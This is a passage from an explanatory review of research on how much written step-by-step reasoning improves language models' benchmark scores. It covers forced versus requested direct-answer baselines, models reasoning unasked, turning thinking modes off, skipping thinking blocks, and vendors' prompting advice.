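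Some of the improvements were large. R1-32B, a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, got 10.0% of the 2024 AIME problems right without help, 13.3% with the sentence, 43.3% with five examples and 56.7% with one example. There were only 30 problems, so these scores mean 3, 4, 13 and 17 correct answers, and the advantage of one example over five could easily be chance.

How the models behaved without help matters most. Ge and colleagues gave them a bare template, with the word "Question" before the problem and the word "Answer" after it. On MATH problems, the models often wrote fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. On the AIME, they often wrote at great length instead. R1-32B averaged 414 reflections per problem, such as "Wait", which looks more like a loop than reasoning. Ge and colleagues had the program always pick the likeliest token, a setting known to encourage repetition.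 Adding five worked examples cut the average to 2.6 reflections.

R1-32B's scores on MATH support this reading. The model scored 42.3% with the bare template and 79.0% with examples, whereas Venhoff and colleagues measured 97.5% for the same model on 500 MATH problems when it reasoned as usual. The worked examples seem to have partly repaired a setup in which the model was working badly, since its score with them was still below the score for its normal reasoning.

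The two studies therefore conflict much less than their conclusions suggest. Wharton added an instruction to commercial models that were already reasoning, while Ge and colleagues often added one to models whose reasoning had failed to start or stop. The results for R1-8B fit this account. Its unaided AIME score of 36.7% was the best of all the models, but it fell to 23.3% with five examples and 3.3% with the step-by-step instruction. Someone would need to repeat the experiment with the chat format the models were trained on and settings that cause less repetition to settle the matter. If examples still brought large gains, Ge and colleagues would be right that reasoning models need them.

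### What developers advise

Developers' prompting guides largely agree with Wharton about the instruction, though they differ on examples. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for o3, o4-mini and related models and now a legacy document, calls "think step by step" unnecessary for these models and warns that it can make results worse. For GPT-5.5, a later model, OpenAI still advises against prescribing the steps unless the exact path matters.

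The instruction to think step by step can still be useful when a model's reasoning is off. OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 a setting without reasoning tokens and told developers that a well-aimed prompt could still make the model reason more carefully, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1*. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, also describes asking for steps as a fallback when thinking is off. When thinking is on, Anthropic recommends a general prompt such as "think thoroughly" over a detailed plan, because the model's own approach is often better than one a person would write.

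*DeepSeek-R1* advises users to leave out worked examples, describe the problem directly and specify the answer format. OpenAI's guide for its o-series models suggests trying without examples first, then adding a few only for complex requirements and matching them closely to the instructions. Anthropic is more positive about examples and says they shape how Claude approaches similar problems in its thinking. These positions may all be right for the models concerned, but the guides don't give the scores needed to check them.

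Anthropic also recommends asking most of its models to check their answers before finishing, particularly in coding and mathematics. Claude Opus 5 is an exception, because it already checks its work and the extra instruction can make it check too much. In Anthropic's tests, described in the same guide, telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort or above, so the company tells developers to lower the effort setting instead.

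## Thirty-six models in 2026: how unrequested reasoning hides the gain

The gain from written reasoning is a model's score when asked to reason step by step minus its score when asked to answer directly. The direct score is harder to trust because, as Meincke and colleagues noted, many recent models write out their working unasked. When a model does this in the "direct" condition, the difference between the scores understates the effect of reasoning. Ariel and colleagues compare this to an A/B test in which the control group also gets the change. They found that unrequested reasoning hid most of the gain for the most accurate of their 36 models.

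### Three ways to get an answer

Every model answered every question in three conditions. All the prompts asked for the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box. The chain-of-thought prompt also included Kojima's sentence, "Let's think step by step." The requested baseline prompt asked for the answer alone.

The forced baseline used the same request as the requested baseline, but the researchers also started the model's reply with the opening of the box, `\boxed{`, a technique called prefilling. The model processes prefilled text just as it would its own. It had to continue from there and could write at most 16 tokens.

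One of the questions is about a boy called Remmy, who wants to divide 10 by 2/3 but can't remember how. By what number should he multiply 10? The answer is 3/2. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave these replies:

- With the step-by-step prompt, it wrote 218 tokens and answered 3/2.
- When the prompt said "Give only the final answer, without any working", it explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. It wrote 84 tokens and answered 3/2.
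- When the researchers started the box for it, it filled in 10 × 3/2, which took 12 tokens and was wrong.

On this question, the step-by-step prompt did no better than the requested answer, but it got the right answer where the forced answer was wrong. The forced answer was close, though, since it contains the right multiplier inside an expression for the whole division. Steps don't always prevent this kind of slip. In *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026), a model correctly worked out that 10 × 3/2 is 15, then told Remmy to multiply 10 by 15.

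The main panel had 29 models of up to 35 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, all open-weight (anyone can download and run them). The whole experiment, which took 556,708 requests per model, was repeated on six larger models, the biggest with 675 billion parameters. Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, answered a smaller sample of the questions. Every model that had a thinking mode ran with it off.

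The questions came from GSM8K, from the part of MATH-500 (500 competition problems) that has numeric answers, and from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. Ariel and colleagues held back a fourth set, HotpotQA, to test their findings after they had finished analysing the others. Its questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Some of its answers are long names, so they allowed 64 tokens for its forced baseline.

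Small changes in the wording or layout of a prompt can change a model's score, so the researchers ran each condition under 24 templates that differed in phrasing, separators and other surface details. A program picked these templates at random from a larger bank. The researchers averaged each model's gain over the 24 and set aside another 24 to test decisions based on those gains.

### Answers that ran past 16 tokens

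Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline, and write w for the share of a model's requested answers that are long. On average, w was 43% on both sets of mathematics problems and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K, so some obeyed the request every time and at least one never did.

The prompt's wording made a large difference. When the prompt gave no instruction about showing working, w on GSM8K was 100%. Even when it forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were long.

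A long answer may contain no reasoning, because a model can use up 16 tokens by restating the question. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Opus 5, check 2,525 answers for at least one step towards the solution that the question didn't already state. Two people labelled 150 of the same answers, and each agreed with Claude on about 85%, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. At most 1% of the short answers had a new step. Among long answers, 44% had one on BIG-Bench Hard, 63% on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500. So w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons, and for the panel it is well above the true rate.

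The long answers were also much more accurate than forced ones. On the MATH-500 questions where models gave long requested answers, those answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers from the same models to the same questions and 46.9% for answers after a step-by-step prompt. The long answers thus achieved about 70% of the step-by-step prompt's improvement over forced answers. Where the requested answers were short, they were right 24.3% of the time, and the forced answers 27.9%.

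Models tended to reason only slightly more on harder questions. Ariel and colleagues rated each question's difficulty by how often the other models' forced answers were wrong. Each extra 10 points of difficulty multiplied the odds of a long answer by 1.11, which would raise a 43% chance to about 46%.

The best evidence that unrequested reasoning caused the higher scores comes from rewording the request. The researchers reran the mathematics questions with four versions of the sentence that asks for the final answer, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Some versions produced more long answers than others. In all 13 models on GSM8K and all 15 on MATH-500 whose w varied by at least 20 points between versions, accuracy was higher when the model gave more long answers. Forced accuracy barely changed. Because the same models answered the same questions, differences in ability can't explain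 the result.

### A gain of 2.7 points or 16.0

Qwen4-Max was the most accurate model on both sets of mathematics problems in every condition, and it often ignored the request to answer directly. The researchers sampled 80 of Qwen4-Max's long answers, and Claude found a reasoning step in all of them.

On the 398 MATH-500 problems with numeric answers, the step-by-step prompt raised Qwen4-Max's accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced ones. The 95% intervals, which reflect uncertainty from the choice of questions, are 1.5 to 3.9 and 12.5 to 19.5. Most of the requested answers (79%) were long, so the model had already done most of the reasoning that the prompt was supposed to add. The 2.7-point gain is therefore not evidence that written steps have become nearly useless to a strong model.

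A short calculation connects the two gains. Suppose that a model's long requested answers are as accurate as its answers with steps, and its short ones as accurate as its forced answers. Call the accuracy with steps C and the forced accuracy F. The requested accuracy is then a mixture of the two:

requested accuracy = w × C + (1 − w) × F

Subtracting this from C gives the gain over the requested baseline:

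gain over requested = (1 − w) × (C − F)

The last bracket is the gain over the forced baseline, so a model that reasons unasked on a share w of the questions shows only 1 − w of that gain. For Qwen4-Max this gives (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that the researchers measured. They call the result the corrected gain, although it predicts the requested gain from the forced one. Estimating the forced gain from the requested one would require dividing by 1 − w, which becomes unreliable as w approaches 100% and impossible at 100%.

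The table shows Qwen4-Max's results on the 100 questions per benchmark that the other models also answered. Rounding makes some gains differ by 0.1 from the difference between the accuracies.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long requested answers (w) | 76% | 76% | 39% |
| Forced accuracy | 90.2% | 83.9% | 75.9% |
| Requested accuracy | 94.9% | 95.5% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy with steps | 96.3% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
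| Gain over forced | 6.1 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
| Gain over requested | 1.4 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Corrected gain | 1.5 | 3.6 | 9.9 |

On the MATH-500 questions, about 16 in 100 forced answers were wrong, compared with about one in 100 answers with steps. Written steps still made this model much more accurate in 2026, but instructing it to write them added little because it usually did so anyway. The figures may understate the value of steps on unfamiliar problems, since MATH-500 has been public for years and a model that remembers an answer can give it without working it out.

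Eight models in the panel had a thinking mode that the researchers could switch on, so they could compare it with the step-by-step prompt in the same model, which was not possible in the Wharton test. Qwen3-14B got 34.5% of the MATH-500 problems right when forced to answer, 87.8% with the prompt and 97.5% with its thinking mode on. Across all eight models, however, the thinking mode averaged 85.5% and the prompt 90.2%, mainly because three of the models often reached the 30,720-token limit before finishing, and Ariel and colleagues counted unfinished replies as wrong.

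### Which of two models gains more

Requested baselines change the order of models because w, the share of questions on which a model reasons unasked, varies so much. If w were the same for every model, all gains would shrink by the same proportion and the order would stay the same. For example, suppose one model scores 30% when forced to answer directly and 80% with steps, while another scores 40% and 70%. Their forced gains are 50 and 30 points. If the first model reasons unasked on 80% of questions and the second never does, their requested gains are 10 and 30 points, so the second seems to benefit more.

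The 29 models form 406 pairs. Switching baselines reversed which model gained more in 20% of pairs on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500. On BIG-Bench Hard, where 28 models took part, the figure was 18%. Most of the 84 reversals on MATH-500 came from the long answers. When the researchers calculated the difference between baselines from those answers alone, they reproduced 66 of the reversals.

Noise from the choice of template can't explain the reversals, since any two templates under the same baseline put 92% to 96% of pairs in the same order. On MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs with gains more than 5 points apart under both baselines still reversed, so the reversals were not all near-ties. The exact share is less certain because models from the same family resemble each other. Allowing for that, Ariel and colleagues found a plausible range of 7% to 35% on MATH-500.

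The same problem was weaker among the six larger models. The baselines disagreed on 9 of 45 comparisons among them, but on only 3 of the 28 in which the gains were more than 5 points apart. Size didn't predict how often these models reasoned without being asked. On GSM8K, w was 41% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0% for the largest Mistral.

The choice of baseline also affects broader claims about which models and tasks benefit. On MATH-500, an extra 10 points of baseline accuracy went with about 11 points more gain from steps when models were forced to answer, but only 0.3 points more under the requested baseline. The requested baseline therefore made stronger models' advantage look much smaller than it was. Kojima and colleagues' claim that larger models gain more held in 7 of 8 series of models on MATH-500 under the requested baseline but in only 4 under the forced one. On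 BIG-Bench Hard, it held in 6 series under the requested baseline and all 8 under the forced one. Sprague's finding that symbolic tasks gain more than language tasks held under both baselines, with a difference of 14.5 points under the requested one and 18.2 under the forced one.

### Five examples that stopped models reasoning

The five-shot prompts showed a model five example questions with answers, but no working, before the real question. On GSM8K, adding these examples lowered accuracy by an average of 5.67 points from the requested baseline but raised it by an average of 2.87 points from the forced baseline.

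The examples helped models a little with direct answers, but they also showed models that a question is followed by a bare answer, which cut w from 43.7% to 4.0%. In the requested baseline, the examples lowered scores overall because models lost more by leaving out their working than they gained from the help. This loss did not occur in the forced baseline, where models were already answering without working.

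On BIG-Bench Hard, the same examples appeared to bring a gain of 21.72 points in the requested baseline, but most of that gain came from better formatting. The prompt required the answer in a box, which only 56% of replies did without examples and 99% did with examples. When the researchers also accepted correct answers in the wrong format, the gain fell to 1.42 points.

### The cost of choosing models by the wrong baseline

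To estimate how much these reversals matter, Ariel and colleagues imagined a team that runs all 29 models but can use step-by-step reasoning with only a third of them. The team ranks the models by their gains in a small trial and uses step-by-step reasoning with those that gained most.

If the team measures gains against forced answers but then runs the remaining models with a request for the final answer, it spends its budget on models that would have reasoned anyway. Compared with a team that used requested gains, it loses 8.80 points of gain per chosen model on GSM8K, 2.98 on BIG-Bench Hard and 13.08 on MATH-500, where the best possible choice gains 56.01 points per model. The opposite mistake loses 2.42 to 3.00 points on these three sets.

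Multiplying each forced gain by 1 − w avoids most of the loss. On MATH-500, this reduced the shortfall relative to the best possible choice from 13.2 points to 0.8. Counting w on 50 questions was enough, because the result almost perfectly matched that of the full run. A team that doesn't yet know how it will run its models can split its trial equally between the two baselines. On GSM8K, this reduced the worst-case loss from 2.78 points to 1.83.

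Few teams face this exact choice. More often, they decide whether a particular model should write steps at all, and the baseline mattered much less for that decision. When the rule was to use steps if the trial gain exceeded 5 points, the two baselines led to different decisions for only 7% to 12% of models, because most models gained far more than 5 points under either baseline. Deciding by the wrong baseline lost an average of between 0.11 and 1.57 points across all the models.

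### Whether forcing an answer is fair

Forcing an answer may make it worse for reasons other than the lack of written reasoning. Models rarely have to continue a reply that someone else began, and the box may be an awkward place to start. If forcing disrupts them, the forced gain is larger than the true benefit of written reasoning.

There is some evidence that starting a model's reply disrupts its answer as well as cutting out reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) started four models' replies with "The answer is" and an open box. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH fell to 32.76%, from 83.78% with thinking switched off and no other restriction. Much of that drop must come from lost reasoning, because models with thinking off still reasoned visibly on nearly all of these problems. Yes-or-no questions are better evidence of disruption, because models told to answer them without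 reasoning did so visibly in only 0.12% of replies, which left almost no reasoning to remove. Starting the reply still lowered accuracy by 9.27 points compared with that instruction. Some models left the box empty or unclosed, and some reasoned inside it or corrected themselves afterwards, but Lei and colleagues scored only the first box.

The 16-token limit in the experiment by Ariel and colleagues leaves much less room for reasoning inside the box. They also checked whether forcing harmed the models by comparing forced answers with short answers that the models gave on their own. In the median model, forced answers scored 0.1 points higher than short answers to the same questions on MATH-500 and 3.4 points higher on GSM8K, so forcing did no general harm. On BIG-Bench Hard, the researchers also restricted forced answers to the listed options so that every reply was readable, and the baselines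 still disagreed on 21% of pairs.

In a few models, forcing changed the answers in a way that reasoning can't explain. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got 36.2% of MATH-500 questions right when asked for the answer and 50.7% when the researchers started the box, though it gave long answers to only 4% of the questions. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B also did better when forced. For these two models, the requested baseline exaggerates the gain from steps. Leaving out Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lowers the share of reversed pairs on MATH-500 from 21% to 18%.

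Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, tested a related method. They stopped a model partway through its reasoning, closed the reasoning block and took the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability. When they took the answer this way after the model had finished reasoning, it matched the model's ordinary answer 98.3% to 100% of the time. That is reassuring about the readout, though they warn that it is still not a natural continuation, and agreement after full reasoning doesn't prove that forcing an answer is harmless before the model has done any reasoning.

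Their results for shorter reasoning are more useful here. On 500 multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% when stopped after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192. Accuracy rose gradually, but if interruption alone had caused the low starting score, it should have jumped once the model had any reasoning to build on. Swapping in reasoning about a different question lowered accuracy by 17.8 points, so the content of the steps mattered as well.

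Another option is to cap the length of the reply without starting it for the model. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, allowed direct answers of 32 or 64 tokens on most tasks. For three older models without built-in reasoning, written steps then raised scores by 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and MATH, and by at most 4.6 on two sets of multiple-choice questions that depend mostly on knowledge. The cap avoids the unnatural opening, but a model that starts explaining will run out of tokens before it reaches its answer, which makes direct answers look worse than they are. Kurtulush replies that 32 tokens were plenty for scores of up to 95% on the multiple-choice questions. Those need only a letter, however, and models are less inclined to explain before giving one.

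Forcing therefore seems a reasonable way to estimate what most models can do without written steps, but it can mislead for a single model. An easy way to check is to compare the model's forced answers with its own short requested answers. For a company that will just ask its model for the answer, the requested baseline is the right one anyway, because it describes what customers will get.

### Why the correction failed on HotpotQA

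On HotpotQA, the two baselines still disagreed on 21% of pairs, compared with 13% for two templates under the same baseline. Multiplying by 1 − w did not fix this.

The calculation assumes that long answers usually contain reasoning. HotpotQA's answers are often long names, and only 20% of the answers over 16 tokens contained a reasoning step. Raising the threshold to 64 tokens removed most of the long names but also missed 87% of the answers that contained reasoning.

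Steps also added very little on these questions. The median gain over the forced baseline was 0.7 points, and w averaged 37%, so the correction would change a typical gain by about a quarter of a point. Other differences between the baselines were much larger. In the requested baseline, for example, 5.5% of replies copied the placeholder from the instructions into the box. Before checking the held-out templates, Ariel and colleagues had predicted that long answers would explain at least half of the variation between baselines, but long answers explained 1% to 2% of it.

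This failure limits the correction to short-answer tasks where written steps help a good deal. Even on those tasks its success varied, with the number of wrongly ordered pairs falling from 84 to 24 on MATH-500 but only from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. It probably worked so well for Qwen4-Max because nearly all of that model's long answers contained reasoning, as the calculation assumes.

### The 16 published comparisons

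Ariel and colleagues reviewed published claims about which models benefit most from a prompting method, and found 20 that compared the method with a direct answer. In 16 of them, nothing prevented the model from reasoning before it answered. The model was asked for the answer alone in six of those 16, given the question or task without that request in six, and shown examples that contained only answers in four.

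The six comparisons that gave only the question or task have the least reliable baselines if their models behaved like the panel models, which all wrote long answers to every GSM8K question when given no instruction about working. The four that used examples, including the 2022 experiments by Wei and colleagues, probably have much more reliable baselines. In the five-shot test, examples of this kind nearly stopped unrequested reasoning. Many of the models in the older studies also hadn't yet learned to reason without being asked.

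Several of the 16 tested something other than step-by-step reasoning, such as prompts that give a model a persona or appeal to its emotions. A model may reason unasked both with and without such a prompt, and then the calculation with w doesn't apply.

Two of the comparisons that asked for the answer alone bear directly on written steps. The Wharton test concluded that steps help mainly the models that don't already reason, which is the result that merely asking models not to reason would tend to produce. Liu and colleagues found that written steps lowered GPT-4o's score on artificial grammars by 23 points. Unrequested reasoning shrinks measured losses as well as gains, so if GPT-4o sometimes reasoned when asked not to, the true harm was larger.

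None of this proves the published conclusions wrong. Researchers who kept their models' replies can check for a problem in a few minutes by counting the long ones. Ariel and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a gain also state how they obtained the direct answers and how often those answers were long.

### Models that allow neither baseline

Neither baseline works properly for several of the strongest models, because customers can't turn off the models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that one of them, Claude Fable 5.1, also rejects any request in which the customer has written the start of the reply. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is a partial exception because, at high effort or below, customers can use a setting that turns off its thinking at the start of a reply.

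A researcher can still ask such a model for the answer alone, but a short reply is now little evidence that the model didn't reason, since it may generate thousands of hidden tokens before printing a single number. The number of reasoning tokens billed is a better guide, and Ariel and colleagues confirmed that it was zero for Qwen4-Max. If a model's reasoning can't be turned off, researchers can compare more reasoning with less by changing the effort setting, but they can't measure how the model would perform with none.

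## Models told to answer without thinking

Turning off a model's thinking mode removes the separate block of reasoning, but the model can still write its working in the reply, and on mathematics it nearly always does. Lei and colleagues measured how often six models do this, how well they follow a prompt that forbids it, and how much their accuracy drops when they follow it. The results also change how to interpret a 2025 experiment in which a reasoning model did well "without thinking", because that model skipped its thinking block but still wrote a worked solution.

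### Six settings and six benchmarks

The six models were three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (4, 32 and 235 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each answered questions from six benchmarks. BoolQ and StrategyQA have yes-or-no questions. MMLU and a harder version, MMLU-Pro, are multiple choice. GSM8K and MATH are open-ended, so the model has to produce the answer itself.

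The settings ran from full reasoning to almost none:

1. Thinking mode on.
2. Thinking mode off, with no further instruction.
3. Thinking mode off, with "Think step by step."
4. Thinking mode off, with "A very short lead-in is allowed, but do not explain."
5. Thinking mode off, with "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."
6. Thinking mode off, with the reply already started for the model, much like the forced baseline but without the 16-token limit.

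Gemini's lowest setting is "minimal", so its thinking was never fully off. The researchers ran the sixth setting only on the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

### Measuring an answer without thinking

The length of a reply is a poor guide to whether it contains reasoning. Lei and colleagues give six replies to "42+79=?", all ending in the same answer. One is the bare answer, two work out the sum, two add filler or text on another subject, and one includes something relevant but no step towards the answer. A reply as short as "40 + 70 is 110, 2 + 9 is 11, so 121" would count as reasoning, but a long paragraph about the importance of arithmetic would not.

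The empty-thinking rate is the share of replies that consist only of a readable final answer in the required format. One of the six replies does, so the rate here is 17%. The explicit inference rate is the share with at least one visible step towards the answer, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. Two of the six replies (33%) have one. The other three count towards neither rate. Lei and colleagues also scored how closely the text before the answer relates to the question, but a model can score well on that by restating the question.

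GPT-5.5 judged whether each reply contained a reasoning step, seeing only the question and the text before the answer. Five people labelled a sample of 600 replies and agreed with its judgments 98.8% of the time on average. Both rates describe visible text, so they don't measure computation inside the network.

### What the switch turns off

The table shows the share of replies with visible inference, across all six models.

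| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking off, told to answer without any reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its open-ended answers. Turning thinking on or off in mathematics therefore mostly changes whether the reasoning is long or short. The largest Qwen model scored 94.2% on GSM8K with thinking on and 95.3% with it off. On MATH, it scored 73.3% with thinking on and 75.9% with it off, though a limit of 8,192 tokens may have cut off some of its longer reasoning. The two smaller Qwen models had only 4,096 tokens with thinking on, which is too few for a fair comparison on hard problems.

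With thinking turned off, adding "Think step by step" changed the Qwen models' accuracy on GSM8K and MATH by at most one point, because they were already writing steps. On StrategyQA, where they usually gave a bare yes or no, the same instruction raised their accuracy by 3.5 to 5.4 points. So the instruction from 2022 could still help newer models on questions where they didn't write out their reasoning by default.

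### What obeying a strict instruction costs

On the open-ended questions, telling the models to answer without any reasoning raised the share of bare answers from almost zero to roughly 40% and lowered accuracy by about 15 points. These are averages over the five models whose thinking could be turned fully off, and the results split sharply between models.

| Model | Bare answers, GSM8K | Change in accuracy, GSM8K | Bare answers, MATH | Change in accuracy, MATH |
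|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

The smallest and largest Qwen models ignored the instruction to answer without thinking and lost almost no accuracy, while the others obeyed on many or most questions and lost a lot. Qwen3-32B usually obeyed on GSM8K, where its accuracy roughly halved, and usually disobeyed on MATH, where its accuracy fell only slightly. GPT-5.4 gives the cleanest estimate of how much ordinary written steps help, because it complied almost every time. A researcher who used this instruction to get direct answers would find that steps added 28.5 points for GPT-5.4 on MATH and almost nothing for Qwen3-235B, but only because Qwen3-235B had kept writing them.

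On one MATH problem, Qwen3-4B with thinking off wrote 61 words and correctly answered −9. When told to answer directly, it gave 9. Lei and colleagues suggest that it had skipped the working needed to account for the word "smallest" in the question.

Qwen3-32B scored lower on MATH under a milder ban on reasoning than under a stricter one. It scored 72.3% with thinking off, 66.1% when told to give no reasoning, and 36.9% when told that it could write a short lead-in but not an explanation. The most likely reason is that the model followed the milder instruction more closely.

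Gemini's accuracy rose by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 12.6 on MATH under the strict instruction. However, Gemini never gave a strictly bare answer, and its thinking was still on, at the minimal level. Formatting may account for some of the rise, since about 13% of Gemini's replies across the first five settings lacked a readable answer box, compared with almost none of GPT-5.4's.

Starting the reply for the model didn't always stop the reasoning either. Qwen3-4B filled in the answer box and then reasoned anyway in 98.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. When asked about a giant crab and a king-size mattress, Qwen3-235B answered yes, compared the crab's leg span with the mattress, and then changed its answer to no. Putting the same opening words at the end of the user's message had little effect, and the models went back to writing out their reasoning on open-ended questions.

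### Why yes-or-no questions are different

On the two yes-or-no benchmarks, BoolQ and StrategyQA, average accuracy stayed at around 85% whether or not the prompt forbade reasoning. The form of the answer partly explains this, because a model answering yes or no checks a claim it is given, while a model answering an open question has to construct the answer. But BoolQ and StrategyQA also need much less calculation than GSM8K and MATH, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the answer's form from the effect of the question's content.

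Lei and colleagues separated them by rewriting MMLU and MMLU-Pro questions that have numerical answers as yes-or-no and open questions. One question is about the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. In the original version, the model chooses from 2500, 2, 50 and 25. In the yes-or-no version, it says whether 50 is correct. In the open version, it has to find 50 itself. The table shows Qwen3-32B's results on the same questions in each form.

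| Form | Bare answers, thinking off | Visible inference, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, told not to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 62.5% | 36.90% | 78.9% | 69.6% |
| Multiple choice | 10.5% | 86.95% | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| Open-ended | 0% | 90.14% | 52.6% | 40.4% |

The form of the answer clearly affects whether the model writes steps, since nothing else changed between the rows. Its effect on accuracy is harder to judge, because guessing gets half the yes-or-no questions right but far fewer of the others. The open version also counts only an exact numerical match as correct, so a model that rounds differently is marked wrong.

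The content of a question matters as well as its format. Qwen3-32B reasoned visibly on 36.90% of these yes-or-no questions but on none of those from BoolQ and StrategyQA. Forbidding reasoning lowered its accuracy by 9.3 points on these questions, while its accuracy on BoolQ and StrategyQA rose slightly. Accuracy seems to have held steady on those two benchmarks mainly because their questions need little calculation. Forbidding reasoning can still cause errors on yes-or-no questions when the answer takes several operations to work out.

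Comparing subjects within MMLU supports this, because they all use the same four-option format. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer to 95.5% of humanities questions but only 36.4% of those in science and mathematics. The strict instruction lowered its score by 0.3 points in the humanities and 7.3 in science and mathematics. In college mathematics, its score fell from 86% to 66%. In 2024, Sprague and colleagues found the same divide between calculation and other tasks, using prompts that asked for steps rather than forbade them.

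### Skipping the thinking block

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) removed a model's long deliberation but still let it write a solution. They mainly used R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. This model normally fills a thinking block with attempts, doubts and checks, then writes a tidy solution. The researchers instead filled the block with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", closed it, and let the model continue.

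In this experiment, the model skipped the long deliberation that usually comes first but still wrote a step-by-step solution. The experiment therefore tests whether a reasoning model needs that deliberation, not how it would do without any written steps. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, skipping the deliberation barely shortened the replies.

One of the problems asks for the product of two numbers greater than 1, x and y, when log<sub>x</sub>(y<sup>x</sup>) and log<sub>y</sub>(x<sup>4y</sup>) both equal 10. If L is log<sub>x</sub>(y), then log<sub>y</sub>(x) is 1/L, and the two conditions become xL = 10 and 4y/L = 10. Multiplying them gives 4xy = 100, so xy = 25. With its thinking on, the model used 6,099 tokens. It reached 25 fairly early, generated text questioning whether the problem could be that simple, and then used most of its remaining reasoning to search for x and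 y numerically before it returned to 25.

When Ma and colleagues set no token limit, skipping the thinking block cut the number of tokens to between a half and a fifth of what the model used with it. On two sets of theorems written for Lean, a program that checks proofs, accuracy was about the same either way. On most of the mathematics and on programming, a single attempt was less accurate without the block.

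The researchers then limited both versions to a similar number of tokens. If a reply reached the limit, the program closed any open thinking block and made the model state its final answer. With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, another school mathematics competition, the model got 51.3% right without the thinking block and 28.9% with it. At around 3,500 tokens, the model did better with the block when it had one attempt at each problem.

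The result at 700 tokens is evidence that a short complete solution works better than the beginning of a long one. That is useful to anyone with a tight token budget, but it doesn't fairly test whether thinking helps. The version that skipped the thinking block usually had room to finish its solution. The version that used the block had to stop partway through a draft that might have run to several thousand tokens, then answer from what it had so far.

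### Several short attempts

Skipping the thinking block shortens replies, which leaves room for more attempts. On pass@k (at least one success in k attempts), the version without the block caught up with full thinking on every benchmark as k increased, while still using fewer tokens. At equal token budgets, it was ahead for nearly every k above 1. Ma and colleagues checked whether the variety of answers explained this, but neither version was consistently more varied on average. The variety was more even from question to question without the block, which they thought might be part of the reason.

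Solving a problem once in many attempts is useful only if there is a way to identify the correct attempt. For proofs, Lean can check each one. On MiniF2F, one of the two sets of theorems, a single attempt with full thinking proved 34.84% of the theorems. Several attempts without the thinking block, checked by Lean, proved 36.38%. Together they used about a quarter as many tokens as the single attempt and, because they ran in parallel, finished in roughly a sixth of the time (measured in tokens).

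Without a checker, the advantage mostly disappears. Ma and colleagues chose the answer by a vote across the attempts, giving more weight to those in which the model was more confident. The table compares the two versions at similar budgets per attempt.

| Problems | Tokens per attempt | Solved at least once, with block | Solved at least once, without block | Correct after voting, with block | Correct after voting, without block |
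|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3,500 | 73.33% | 77.30% | 46.67% | 50.00% |
| AIME 2025 | 3,500 | 40.00% | 53.73% | 30.00% | 33.33% |
| AMC 2023 | 2,400 | 92.50% | 95.00% | 77.50% | 85.00% |
| OlympiadBench | 3,000 | 69.44% | 71.22% | 58.46% | 55.79% |

Each AIME has 30 problems, so the differences after voting amount to one problem on each year's exam. On OlympiadBench, the version with the thinking block scored higher after voting. On AIME 2025, the model without the thinking block found a correct answer to over half the problems in at least one attempt, but voting selected the correct answer for only a third of the exam's problems.

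Ma and colleagues also point out that voting without the block scored 55.79% on OlympiadBench, compared with 54.1% for a single unrestricted attempt with thinking, and took a ninth of the time. This helps someone who needs a quick reply and can run many copies at once. But voting uses many attempts instead of one, so it may not save computation.

### When more thinking helps

How much thinking helps depends a good deal on how hard the problem is. *AdaptThink* (2025) compared answering with and without thinking on MATH-500, which sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty, and found that thinking helped notably only on the hard ones. On simpler problems, an empty thinking block could give more accurate answers with less computation. The researchers then trained models to choose between the two modes for each problem.

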